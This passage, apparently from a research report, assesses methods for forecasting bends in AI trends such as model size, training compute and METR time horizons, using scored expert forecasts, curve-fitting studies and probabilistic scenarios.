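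Finally, the answer should be a probability that someone can score. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An expert who believes the probability is q expects a score of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is lowest at p = q, so exaggerating doesn't pay. One question says little about an expert, because a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on a fifth of the 80% forecasts. Batches are more informative. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, at about 80% each, and expected to get about four right in each list.

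### Forecasts of model size

The best-known forecast of GPT-4's size came from Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 he told Wired, citing conversations with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. The number spread widely on social media. It was more than fifty times Erdil's estimate of the real size, 1.8 trillion.

The rumoured size of 100 trillion parameters was below the trend. The line from GPT-1 to GPT-3 reaches that size in early 2022, so anyone who expected it in March 2023 was already assuming that growth would slow from 1.6 to about 1 order of magnitude a year. Growth slowed further than that, to 0.36 orders of magnitude a year.

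Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the 100-trillion figure in January 2023. In April, a month after GPT-4's release, he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had hit a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Altman knew GPT-4's size and running costs, and he gave this warning of a bend while flagship models were still growing.

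Altman's remark is hard to score, though, because he gave no date, number or measure. The leading models did shrink over the next year and a half, which fits the remark, but open-weight models have since grown larger than GPT-4. OpenAI had also just stopped publishing the sizes of its models, so playing down the importance of size suited the company.

Erdil made two forecasts in December 2024 that come much closer to being scoreable. In the first, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil had GPT-5 and Claude 4 in mind. The sizes of all three models are secret, so the forecast may never be settled.

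Erdil's forecast seems to have been wrong. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion parameters, and Musk's statements imply that the model xAI was using in June 2026 had about half a trillion. The first leading open-weight model above 1.8 trillion was Kimi K3, which came a year later than Erdil expected the new generation. The forecast scores 0.64 if it was wrong and 0.04 if it was right. Erdil was right that model sizes would start growing again.

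The second forecast gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the new generation's release. If that period began with GPT-5 in August 2025, it ends in August 2028, so the forecast is still unresolved. Erdil presented this as a slower pace than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but tenfold in three years is 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, only slightly below the 0.36 for that jump. Moonshot's models grew 2.8 times between July 2025 and July 2026, and two more years at that rate would bring the total to 22 times. Open-weight models are therefore currently on course to exceed the tenfold growth in Erdil's forecast.

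### Forecasts of time horizons

Experts on AI capabilities have revised their forecasts in both directions within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

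In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, a level Cotra thought METR would struggle to measure. Cotra later explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the possibility of a faster recent trend justified raising the figure to 24. The 109-day doubling time that METR had found for the period since 2024 would have given about 62 hours, so Cotra's forecast made a small allowance for a bend.

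In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling, from GPT-5's original 2.3 hours | August 2025 | 18 hours |
| The same doubling, from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, 3.5 hours | August 2025 | 28 hours |
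| Cotra's first median | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| METR's measurement | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Judged on its own terms, the January forecast did well. The March forecast was at least 3.7 times too high, though METR could still report a longer horizon before the year ends. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and accepted that they would change the task mix.

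But the old and new suites aren't comparable enough to distinguish 24 hours from 27. When METR changed suites in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. The human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

The new suite may also give lower readings than the old one. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found implies tenfold growth in a year, but the record horizon grew only 5.6-fold from November 2025 to November 2026. If a difference in scale between the suites explains the whole gap, the best models would have a horizon of about 49 hours on the old suite, above Cotra's 80th percentile. The old readings may have been too high. METR wrote in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0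 to 60%. Cotra's January forecast is therefore correct as worded but perhaps too low in substance, while the March guess looks too high either way.

Greenblatt's forecast is a similar case. He predicted a doubling time of 170 days, but the doubling time within the new suite is about 110 days, so he expected slower progress than we got. The table makes 170 days look about right if we start from GPT-5's revised horizon. The growth rate is the better test, though, because ErnestScribbler found doubling times far more robust than individual horizons.

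Cotra also forecast a top score of 169 on the ECI. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast assumed one more year of growth at the same rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those two models as the leaders of the index in November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is five points above Cotra's forecast, or about four months of growth at the earlier rate. Cotra gave no range, so we can't say whether 174 was a surprise.

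An expert who extends the same line from the same chart as the forecaster isn't an independent check on that line. To find out whether an expert has done this, the forecaster can ask what number the expert started from and what made them adjust it.

### Groups of forecasters

Averaging many people's answers cancels some individual errors but not the errors they share. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them subject specialists and half superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. The institute scored the near-term questions in 2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress.

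One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% probability and the specialists 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Their Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84, much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. The specialists' extra knowledge improved their forecast only slightly.

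The institute now also surveys a panel of several hundred experts repeatedly over several years. This is useful for studying bends because it shows when the same people change their minds.

A smaller and less formal crowd did better on a question with a short deadline. In February 2026 a blogger asked Twitter followers to guess METR's upcoming estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The average guess was 7.9 hours, below METR's estimate of about 12 hours but well within its confidence interval.

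General forecasting skill no longer requires people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the spring of 2025 the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding weak members to a panel makes it worse. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents have probably also reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

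Neither result is specifically about AI trends, but they suggest a better use of experts' time. Software can now give a forecaster a competent reading of the public evidence, so it is most useful to ask insiders for information that isn't public, such as the size of a lab's next training run or why the lab cancelled its last one. Many insiders won't be free to answer.

### Interested parties, herding and vague claims

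People with inside knowledge usually have a stake in the answer. When Feldman gave the 100-trillion figure, Cerebras was promoting hardware for models of that scale. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September one of the five that it had settled had come true. Of the four misses, three came from heads of AI companies:

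- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code
- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

Five prominent predictions are a very small and unrepresentative sample, but all three of these errors were in the direction that suits a company raising money.

Expert forecasts can also leave room to argue about whether they came true. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave a more testable version of this prediction and put its probability at about 6%.

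A forecast can be precisely defined and still be hard to check. Cotra gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, defined as a leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. No company will run that experiment. Questions about figures that will be published anyway, such as parameter counts or benchmark scores, are less interesting but much easier to settle.

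Herding is harder to spot because it looks like agreement. The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly publishes forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. Early in 2026 it reported that within three months one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A second member had moved by a similar amount. The reasons included new models and METR's switch to a new task suite, so part of the shift came from a change in how AI was measured.

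Forecasts shortened again in November, and faster. Days after METR published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's assessment "updated many towards shorter timelines". These forecasters may well be right, but they changed their minds together after reading the same assessment, so their agreement counts as about one piece of evidence. Anthropic had also redacted much of the material behind that assessment.

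In August 2025, a reader raised the same suspicion with Greenblatt, asking whether the longer timelines were an overreaction to a single model. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research page that the release of GPT-5 had only prompted the write-up of a year of evidence.

A forecaster can work out roughly how far one new reading should move an estimate by weighting the reading and the old trend by their precision:

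weight on the new reading = (trend's error)² ÷ ((trend's error)² + (reading's error)²)

The 12-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or a standard error of about 0.28 orders of magnitude (OOM). Extrapolating from the previous record at the old seven-month doubling time gave about 6 hours for that month. A forecaster who trusts the trend to within 0.15 OOM would give the new reading a weight of 22% and raise the estimate from 6 hours to 7. One who trusts it only to within 0.3 OOM would give the reading a weight of 53% and raise the estimate to about 8.7 hours. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours is close to what you get by the end of the year if you start from the full 12 hours and double every 3.6 months. Starting from 8.7 hours gives about 70.

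## How the methods did on past bends

Any method for spotting bends can look good on one example, so a comparison should test every method on several bends under the same rules. Four bends in AI trends are well documented. Growth in training compute slowed around 2018 for frontier models and around 2020 for language models. Growth in parameter counts slowed in 2020 and the counts fell in 2023, while capabilities began improving faster in 2024.

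### Rules for a fair contest

The fair way to compare methods is to replay history. The forecaster starts at an early date, uses only the models released by then, and records whether the method reports a bend and what it forecasts. Then they add the next model and repeat. They choose the rule for reporting a bend before the replay and don't change it. For example, Ho and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.95 for 2024, just under their threshold of 2. If they had lowered the threshold to 1.9 afterwards, the miss would have counted as a success.

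Four measures describe how a method did:

1. **Caught or missed.** Did it report a bend in the right direction within a stated time, such as two years?
2. **Delay.** How long after the bend did the report come?
3. **False alarms.** How many bends did it report per year in which the trend was steady?
4. **Forecast error.** How far off were its forecasts at a fixed distance ahead, compared with simply extending the old line?

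A lower threshold improves the first two measures and worsens the third. Forecast error measures false alarms and missed bends on the same scale. If a forecaster wrongly reports that compute growth has halved, from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM a year, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after six months and a factor of 11 after three years. Missing a real halving makes the forecast too high by the same factors. So both mistakes carry only a small penalty in a contest with a short horizon.

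The delay is hard to measure because the date of a bend is uncertain. The interval for the start of the slowdown in language models' compute runs from April 2019 to December 2021, so a report in December 2021 could have come anywhere from zero to 32 months late.

### What hindsight adds

Someone who tests a trend today already knows roughly where it bent, which affects which series they study and where they start the data. It also helps them find a cause, because with enough candidates, one will usually have about the right date. Participants in the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* considered several candidates for the faster growth in time horizons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, didn't fit because OpenAI had used it in 2022, long before the change. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes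 out its reasoning before answering, matched the timing better but not perfectly, since the fitted trend steepened around February 2024. One participant called an explanation of this kind "annoying retrodiction" that adds up "at least in hindsight".

The data change too, because Epoch AI periodically updates the benchmark results behind the ECI, according to its *Methodology* page. A model's score today may therefore differ from its score a year ago. Release dates can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the bend to April 2024. In its data, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024, four points above the previous best. The table Epoch AI published in September 2026 lists two versions of the model. The May version scores 127.2, which was not a record, and the version that scores 132.7 came out in late September 2024. The earlier data had placed the four-point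 jump four months too early, just after the break test's date for the bend.

No replay of the ECI can be completely fair, because the index didn't exist in 2024. The best a forecaster can do is cut off today's scores at each past date.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of the methods. It tested eight curves on how well each predicted data it had not yet been fitted to.

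| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Changes once, at a date that BIC selects |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
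| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a finite date |

Here t is the time since the first model in the data. None of the eight curves levels off, and the researchers constrained the last five so they could not slow down. The study can therefore show whether progress sped up, and by roughly how much, but it did not test a logistic curve.

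The researchers fitted these curves to four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Because the horizons are already in logarithms, the study's "exponential" curve means that the time horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

The third measure was an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks. They estimated how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then scaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI. The fourth was a similar index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models must write working code for unusual machine learning problems with limited computing power.

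They prepared each data set in four ways:

- only the models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the record on each day, held flat until the next one
- the record on each day, with straight lines between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress

The researchers tested the curves with an expanding window. They fitted each curve to an early stretch of four or five points, measured its error on later data, then added one observation and repeated. The first windows ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They measured errors on the next point and up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. They chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, which prevented them from picking whichever one gave the neatest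 result.

They also checked how easily the ranking changed by dropping one model at a time or, for the daily data, a tenth of the days at a time. A curve joined the set of "best-performing" fits if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 models, beating the winner in one trial was enough.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML a single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules explain this, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little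 to show a modest bend.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong reports that none of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Knowing the cause or searching for the date

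The piecewise line required estimating the break date from the scores. The reasoning split instead sorted models by whether they reason at length. Developers usually announce this, so a forecaster knows on release day which line a model belongs to. Two separate lines can also represent a jump, not only a change in slope. The split also avoids misplacing models released during the several months when the two kinds overlapped, when any single break date would put some of them on the wrong side.

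The split still depends partly on hindsight. Developers were making several changes in the same few months, including using more computing when models answered questions and doing more reinforcement learning, and the researchers say the label doesn't divide models perfectly cleanly. In September 2024, a forecaster could have identified the reasoning models without knowing that this distinction would be the one that mattered.

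Knowing the cause also doesn't reveal the new growth rate. The table below is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the ECI scores from September 2026 to compare two lines, one fitted to the records set by reasoning models and the other to all records since GPT-4. Each line forecasts the record about six months ahead from three past dates.

| Forecast made | Reasoning records so far | Slope of reasoning line, points a year | Forecast from reasoning line | Forecast from single line | Actual record |
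|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 23 | 153.7 | 140.8 | 147.5 |
| April 2025 | 4 | 16 | 154.0 | 148.7 | 150.3 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 13 | 160.7 | 159.5 | 162.5 |

Both missed by about 4 points on average. In December 2024, the forecaster who knew the cause correctly judged that progress had sped up, but had only two models to measure the new pace and overshot by as much as the single line undershot. Three dates are far too few to overturn the April study, which averaged over many more windows, but in these three cases the split's advantage took about a year to appear.

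The researchers warn that they can't pin down a precise growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure. The earlier analysis with a break in April 2024 had the same problem. Its 90% interval for the pace after the break was 13 to 18 points a year, so two forecasts within it could differ by 10 points after two years, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

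### A line drawn in September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested the simplest method, extending a straight line through the frontier scores, from the start of September 2024. They chose that date, days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to be as unfavourable to the line as possible. The line would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

The size of the forecast error depends on where the data start. A line through the ECI's nine record-setting models from December 2021 to May 2024, using the December 2025 scores, forecasts 140 for August 2025, 10 points below GPT-5's score of 150. A line that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and uses the September 2026 scores rises 2.3 points a year and forecasts 131. This 19-point miss equals about 16 months of progress at the pace reasoning models later sustained. The longer history gave a better forecast because it included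 the rapid climb before GPT-4, although those early scores are the least reliable.

No break test could have detected the change on 1 September, because it was not yet in the data. Two weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6 on the current scale, 6.6 points above the previous record. Raising the old trend line by that jump, without changing its slope, would have removed a good part of the forecast error.

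Epoch AI's September 2026 update is a fairer test because it made its forecast before the outcome. It extended the reasoning line to 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. The interval allows for uncertainty in the ECI scores and ordinary scatter around the line. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which was inside the interval at any time that autumn. Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top edge of the interval.

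The scale changed between the September fit and Fable 5.2's score. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the index moved to a new statistical model on 4 November. A week later, the newsletter that reported Fable 5.2's score of 174 listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than before. If Fable 5.2 gained the same three points, it would have scored 171 on the old scale, well within the forecast. If it didn't, the forecast only just held. Anyone using this result as evidence of another acceleration should first rerun the September fit on the new scores.

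### Compute, forecast from GPT-3

Epoch AI checked what a forecaster could have predicted about training compute using only data from before GPT-3's release in May 2020. Since 2010, compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for all notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. The table extends both rates from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It also includes the rate of 2.3 a year from a February 2022 paper by the same researchers, which was the first to report a slowdown among the largest models.

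| Growth rate | Forecast for GPT-4, March 2023 | Forecast for Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.2 times a year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9 times a year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The 2022 paper was right that growth had slowed, but it exaggerated the slowdown and gave the worst forecast for GPT-4. Its forecasts were too low by a factor of six or seven for GPT-4 and nine for Gemini Ultra, while those from the unbroken frontier trend were too high by a factor of three to five. Epoch AI later estimated growth after 2018 at 4.2 times a year, using more data and a different definition of the frontier. A forecaster who has just detected a bend usually has few models from after it, so a growth rate between the old and new ones is often safer.

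### Parameter counts at the end of 2024

Erdil wrote that the trend since GPT-3 would have led people to expect models of close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. The leading models probably had 200 to 400 billion. Extending the line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gives about 8 trillion by then, so 10 trillion is a little high. The table compares this with what other methods would have forecast.

| Method | Based on data up to | Forecast for December 2024 | Times too high |
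|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | May 2020 | 4 quintillion | over 9 million |
| Trend since GPT-3 | March 2023 | about 10 trillion | 25 to 50 |
| No growth after GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 4.5 to 9 |
| Chinchilla recipe, with compute growing fivefold a year | March 2022 | 780 billion | 2 to 4 |
| Logistic curve | April 2022 | about 400 billion | 1 to 2 |

Detecting the 2020 bend removed most of the error, and the fall of 2023 caused the rest. The Chinchilla forecast did well, but its fivefold growth rate comes from later data and its recipe doesn't account for overtraining.

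The logistic curve did best, but only because its ceiling happened to fit the models of late 2024. The ceiling did not fit GPT-4 before them or Kimi K3 after them. Testing on a single date can rank the methods in almost any order, so forecasters should average errors over many dates, as the April study did.

### Four methods on four bends

The table below puts the record together. A dash means that nobody seems to have published a dated call using that method.

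| Bend | Break test | Logistic curve | Causal reasoning | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier compute slows, about 2018 | Slower growth reported in February 2022, four years late | — | Explained in 2024, with little confidence | — |
| Language-model compute slows, about 2020 | Found in 2024, four years late | — | Explained in 2024 as catching up with the frontier | — |
| Parameter counts slow in 2020 and fall in 2023 | Would have reported the 2020 slowdown in December 2021; no test of the 2023 fall | No sign in May 2020; a ceiling far too low by April 2022 | Missed 2020; from March 2022, right about slower growth in open models; missed the demand that shrank models in 2023 | 100 trillion for GPT-4 (August 2021, wrong); race for size ending (April 2023, right direction, no date) |
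| Capabilities speed up, 2024 | Possible speed-up noted in March 2025; dated to April 2024 on data to December 2025 | Growth already past its fastest point (February 2026, wrong so far) | Possible from September 2024; published in April 2026 | Forecasts of August 2025 and January 2026 allowed for too little growth |

Break tests and causal reasoning both have an entry in every row, but most of the calls from break tests came late, partly because of noise and partly because people weren't looking. If frontier growth fell from 6.9x to 4.2x a year in early 2018, with six models a year and scatter of 0.3 OOM, a test would have needed about two and a half years to detect the change. That would have been in mid-2020, some 18 months before anyone reported it. The forecast check on Gopher shows that a test can work quickly when a steep trend with little scatter almost stops.

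The speed-up in time horizons was harder to establish. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that the first suggestion of it, in METR's original report, rested on only six models and was quite speculative. METR's January 2026 update then supported it. Break tests are most useful for confirming suspected bends like this one, and for stopping people from explaining bends that the data don't show.

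Causal reasoning is the only method that could have given a useful new growth rate before there was much data from after the bend, as the Chinchilla recipe did for open models in 2022. It fails when nobody has considered the real cause, and even after a bend it can leave the cause uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed in 2018 because early experiments were small for the computing power available, so developers could grow them quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. This sounds plausible, but the researchers say they don't have enough information to know the cause.

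Experts did best when they had inside information. Altman's remark came a month after GPT-4, too soon for outsiders to test whether models would shrink. But the 100-trillion rumour was also attributed to inside sources, and a listener in 2021 would have struggled to tell a good insider tip from a bad one. Logistic curves have the weakest record of the four methods. Both of their dated results were wrong about what came next, and nobody seems to have tried one for compute.

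### How much four cases can prove

There have been too few past bends to show much about how well the methods work. If a method caught three bends out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 19% to 99%. Distinguishing a method that catches 80% of bends from one that catches 50% would take nearly 40 bends for each method, or somewhat fewer if both were tested on the same ones, and AI trends have produced only about one well-documented bend every two years.

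The four cases aren't independent either. Language models make up much of the frontier, so the two slowdowns in compute involve some of the same models, and slower compute growth helped to flatten parameter counts. The evidence is closer to two or three separate cases.

A bigger problem is that all four cases are on the list because the trend bent, so a method that reported a bend every month would score four out of four. Measuring false alarms requires trends that stayed straight, and people rarely write about those. The April study has only one, WeirdML, and even there noise could mask a small bend. Forecasters who want a false-alarm rate have to get it from simulations or from the long histories of other technologies. In simulations, Ho and colleagues found a worrying rate of 38% for their own method.

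## Making a forecast that allows for a bend

Since no method reliably warns of a bend in time, a safer plan is to estimate the probability of a bend and build it into the forecast. The forecaster has to choose how much history to use when estimating today's growth rate, how likely a bend is each year, and how fast growth would be afterwards, then combine the possibilities into one forecast.

### How much history to use

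Discarding all the data from before an apparent bend, which is the usual advice, can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. The older data bias the estimated growth rate towards its old value, but they also reduce the noise in the estimate.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose log size follows a random walk with drift, and the forecaster averages the yearly growth over v₂ years since the bend and the last v₁ years before it. If growth changed by Δ and the yearly shocks have standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the estimated growth rate is

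Δ² × (v₁ / (v₁ + v₂))² + s² / (v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. For illustration, the table uses s = 0.2 OOM and gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, in OOM a year.

| Old years included | Slowdown of 0.16, one year ago | Slowdown of 0.16, two years ago | Slowdown of 0.35, one year ago | Slowdown of 0.35, two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
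| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

If growth slows by 0.16 orders of magnitude per year, from about 5 times a year to 3.5, including some data from before the slowdown improves the estimate. If it slows by 0.35, from 4.5 times a year to 2, each year of old data makes the estimate worse. Pesaran and Timmermann proved that, for regressions in general, old data are more useful when the change is small, when little time has passed since it, and when the data became noisier afterwards.

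A forecaster doesn't know the size of a recent bend. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break. A method that estimated the break's date and size and then calculated the best window of data generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data. For large breaks, it worked well to estimate the date and use only later data. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from many starting dates worked better than looking for the break. When there was no break, this averaging reduced accuracy by only two or three percent.

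*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure exists. Newer methods use the data to choose the window. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this lost little accuracy when there was no break and cut errors by more than a quarter when there was one. But these methods need long series. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside the last quarter of 100 to 200 observations to compare windows, while a series of frontier AI models may have only 20.

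Averaging over starting dates is therefore the most practical choice for AI trends. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations per estimated coefficient, so each line, which has two coefficients, needs at least four to six models. In a rough check using training compute, averaging the logarithms of the two growth rates available in February 2022, 2.3 and 6.9 times a year, gives 4.0 times a year. Projecting forward from GPT-3 at that rate comes within about a quarter of Epoch AI's compute estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is only one case, and the average worked because one rate was too high and the other too low.

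### Three years with a chance of a slowdown

Suppose training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, and each year there is a 20% chance that growth falls to 2-fold a year and stays there. Over three years there are four possible outcomes.

| Growth slows in | Chance | Total growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20% | 8 times |
| Year two | 16% | 18 times |
| Year three | 13% | 41 times |
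| None of the three years | 51% | 91 times |

The median forecast is 91 times, the same as on the unbroken trend, while averaging the logarithms gives about 39 times. There is a one in five chance of only 8 times.

The median is sensitive to the yearly chance of a bend and to the length of the forecast. If the yearly chance rises from 20% to 21%, the median drops from 91 times to 41 times. If the chance stays at 20% but the forecast runs for a fourth year, the median is 182 times, less than half of the 410 times that the unbroken trend gives. So the forecaster should report the whole distribution.

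Growth could also speed up, so the forecast can add a 10% chance each year that growth rises to sevenfold a year, about the pace of frontier compute before 2018. It can allow at most one bend.

| | Slowdown only | Slowdown or speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8 times | 8 times |
| Median | 91 times | 91 times |
| Average in log terms | 39 times | 51 times |
| 90th percentile | 91 times | 220 times |
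| Chance of no bend | 51% | 34% |

The median hasn't moved, although the trend it extends now has only about a one in three chance of lasting.

The supply of AI chips is a reason to trim the top of the range. The world's stock of these chips has been tripling each year, and at that rate it will be 27 times as large in three years. A training run 91 times as large as today's would then need 3.4 times the present share of the stock, unless runs also got longer. A run 343 times as large, the result of a speed-up in year one, would need almost 13 times the present share, so that outcome deserves a probability below its current 10%.

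A real forecast should also allow for uncertainty about the current rate and for yearly shocks. The easiest way is to simulate several thousand futures, drawing the current rate, the year of any bend, the new rate and the shocks at random each time. In 2004, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann developed a formal version that estimates the size and spacing of future breaks from past ones. It forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons.

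### Where the yearly chance comes from

Past AI trends give a rough estimate of how often bends occur. Frontier compute has about 16 years of usable data, language-model compute 9, parameter counts 8 and the ECI 5, for a total of 38 trend-years. These contain four well-documented bends, or about 11% a year for each trend. With only four events, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 27%. The evidence is weaker than that interval implies, because the series overlap and people studied them partly because they bent.

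Trends in older technologies have lasted longer. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looked at 11 series, including tractor efficiency, bridge spans and land speed records. It counted 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years and 18 plateaus averaging 21. That is 18 stops in about 460 years of progress, or 4% a year. The researchers judged the plateaus by eye and counted mostly full stops, so including milder slowdowns would raise the figure. Fast progress also stopped. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stayed flat for 19 years.

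Upward breaks are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found ten jumps in 37 technology trends, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. But these are jumps rather than bends, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* notes that the researchers mostly picked cases that looked discontinuous.

A default of about a 10% chance of a bend each year therefore seems fair, and using 20% needs a specific reason. At 10%, the trend in the example has a 73% chance of lasting three years without a bend, and the log average rises to 58 times.

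A limit with an expected date can justify giving some years a higher chance of a bend than others. For example, training runs are expected to reach a limit on their length around 2027, so the forecaster might use yearly chances of 10%, 30% and 20% instead of 20% every year. The trend's chance of surviving all three years is still about 50%, but the chance of only 8-fold growth halves to 10%.

The rate after a bend also has precedents:

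| Slowdown | Before | After | Share of the old slope that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, about 2018 | 6.9 times a year | 4.2 | 74% |
| Language-model compute, about 2020 | about 10 | 5.0 | 70% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2023 to 2024 | about 6 | 2.5 | 51% |

The chip figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If growth fell from 4.5 to 2 times a year, the slope would be only 46% of what it was, a sharper slowdown than any of these. A slowdown like the two in training compute would reduce growth to about 3 times a year, and the worst-case growth over three years would be 27 times instead of 8.

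### Epoch AI's three scenarios

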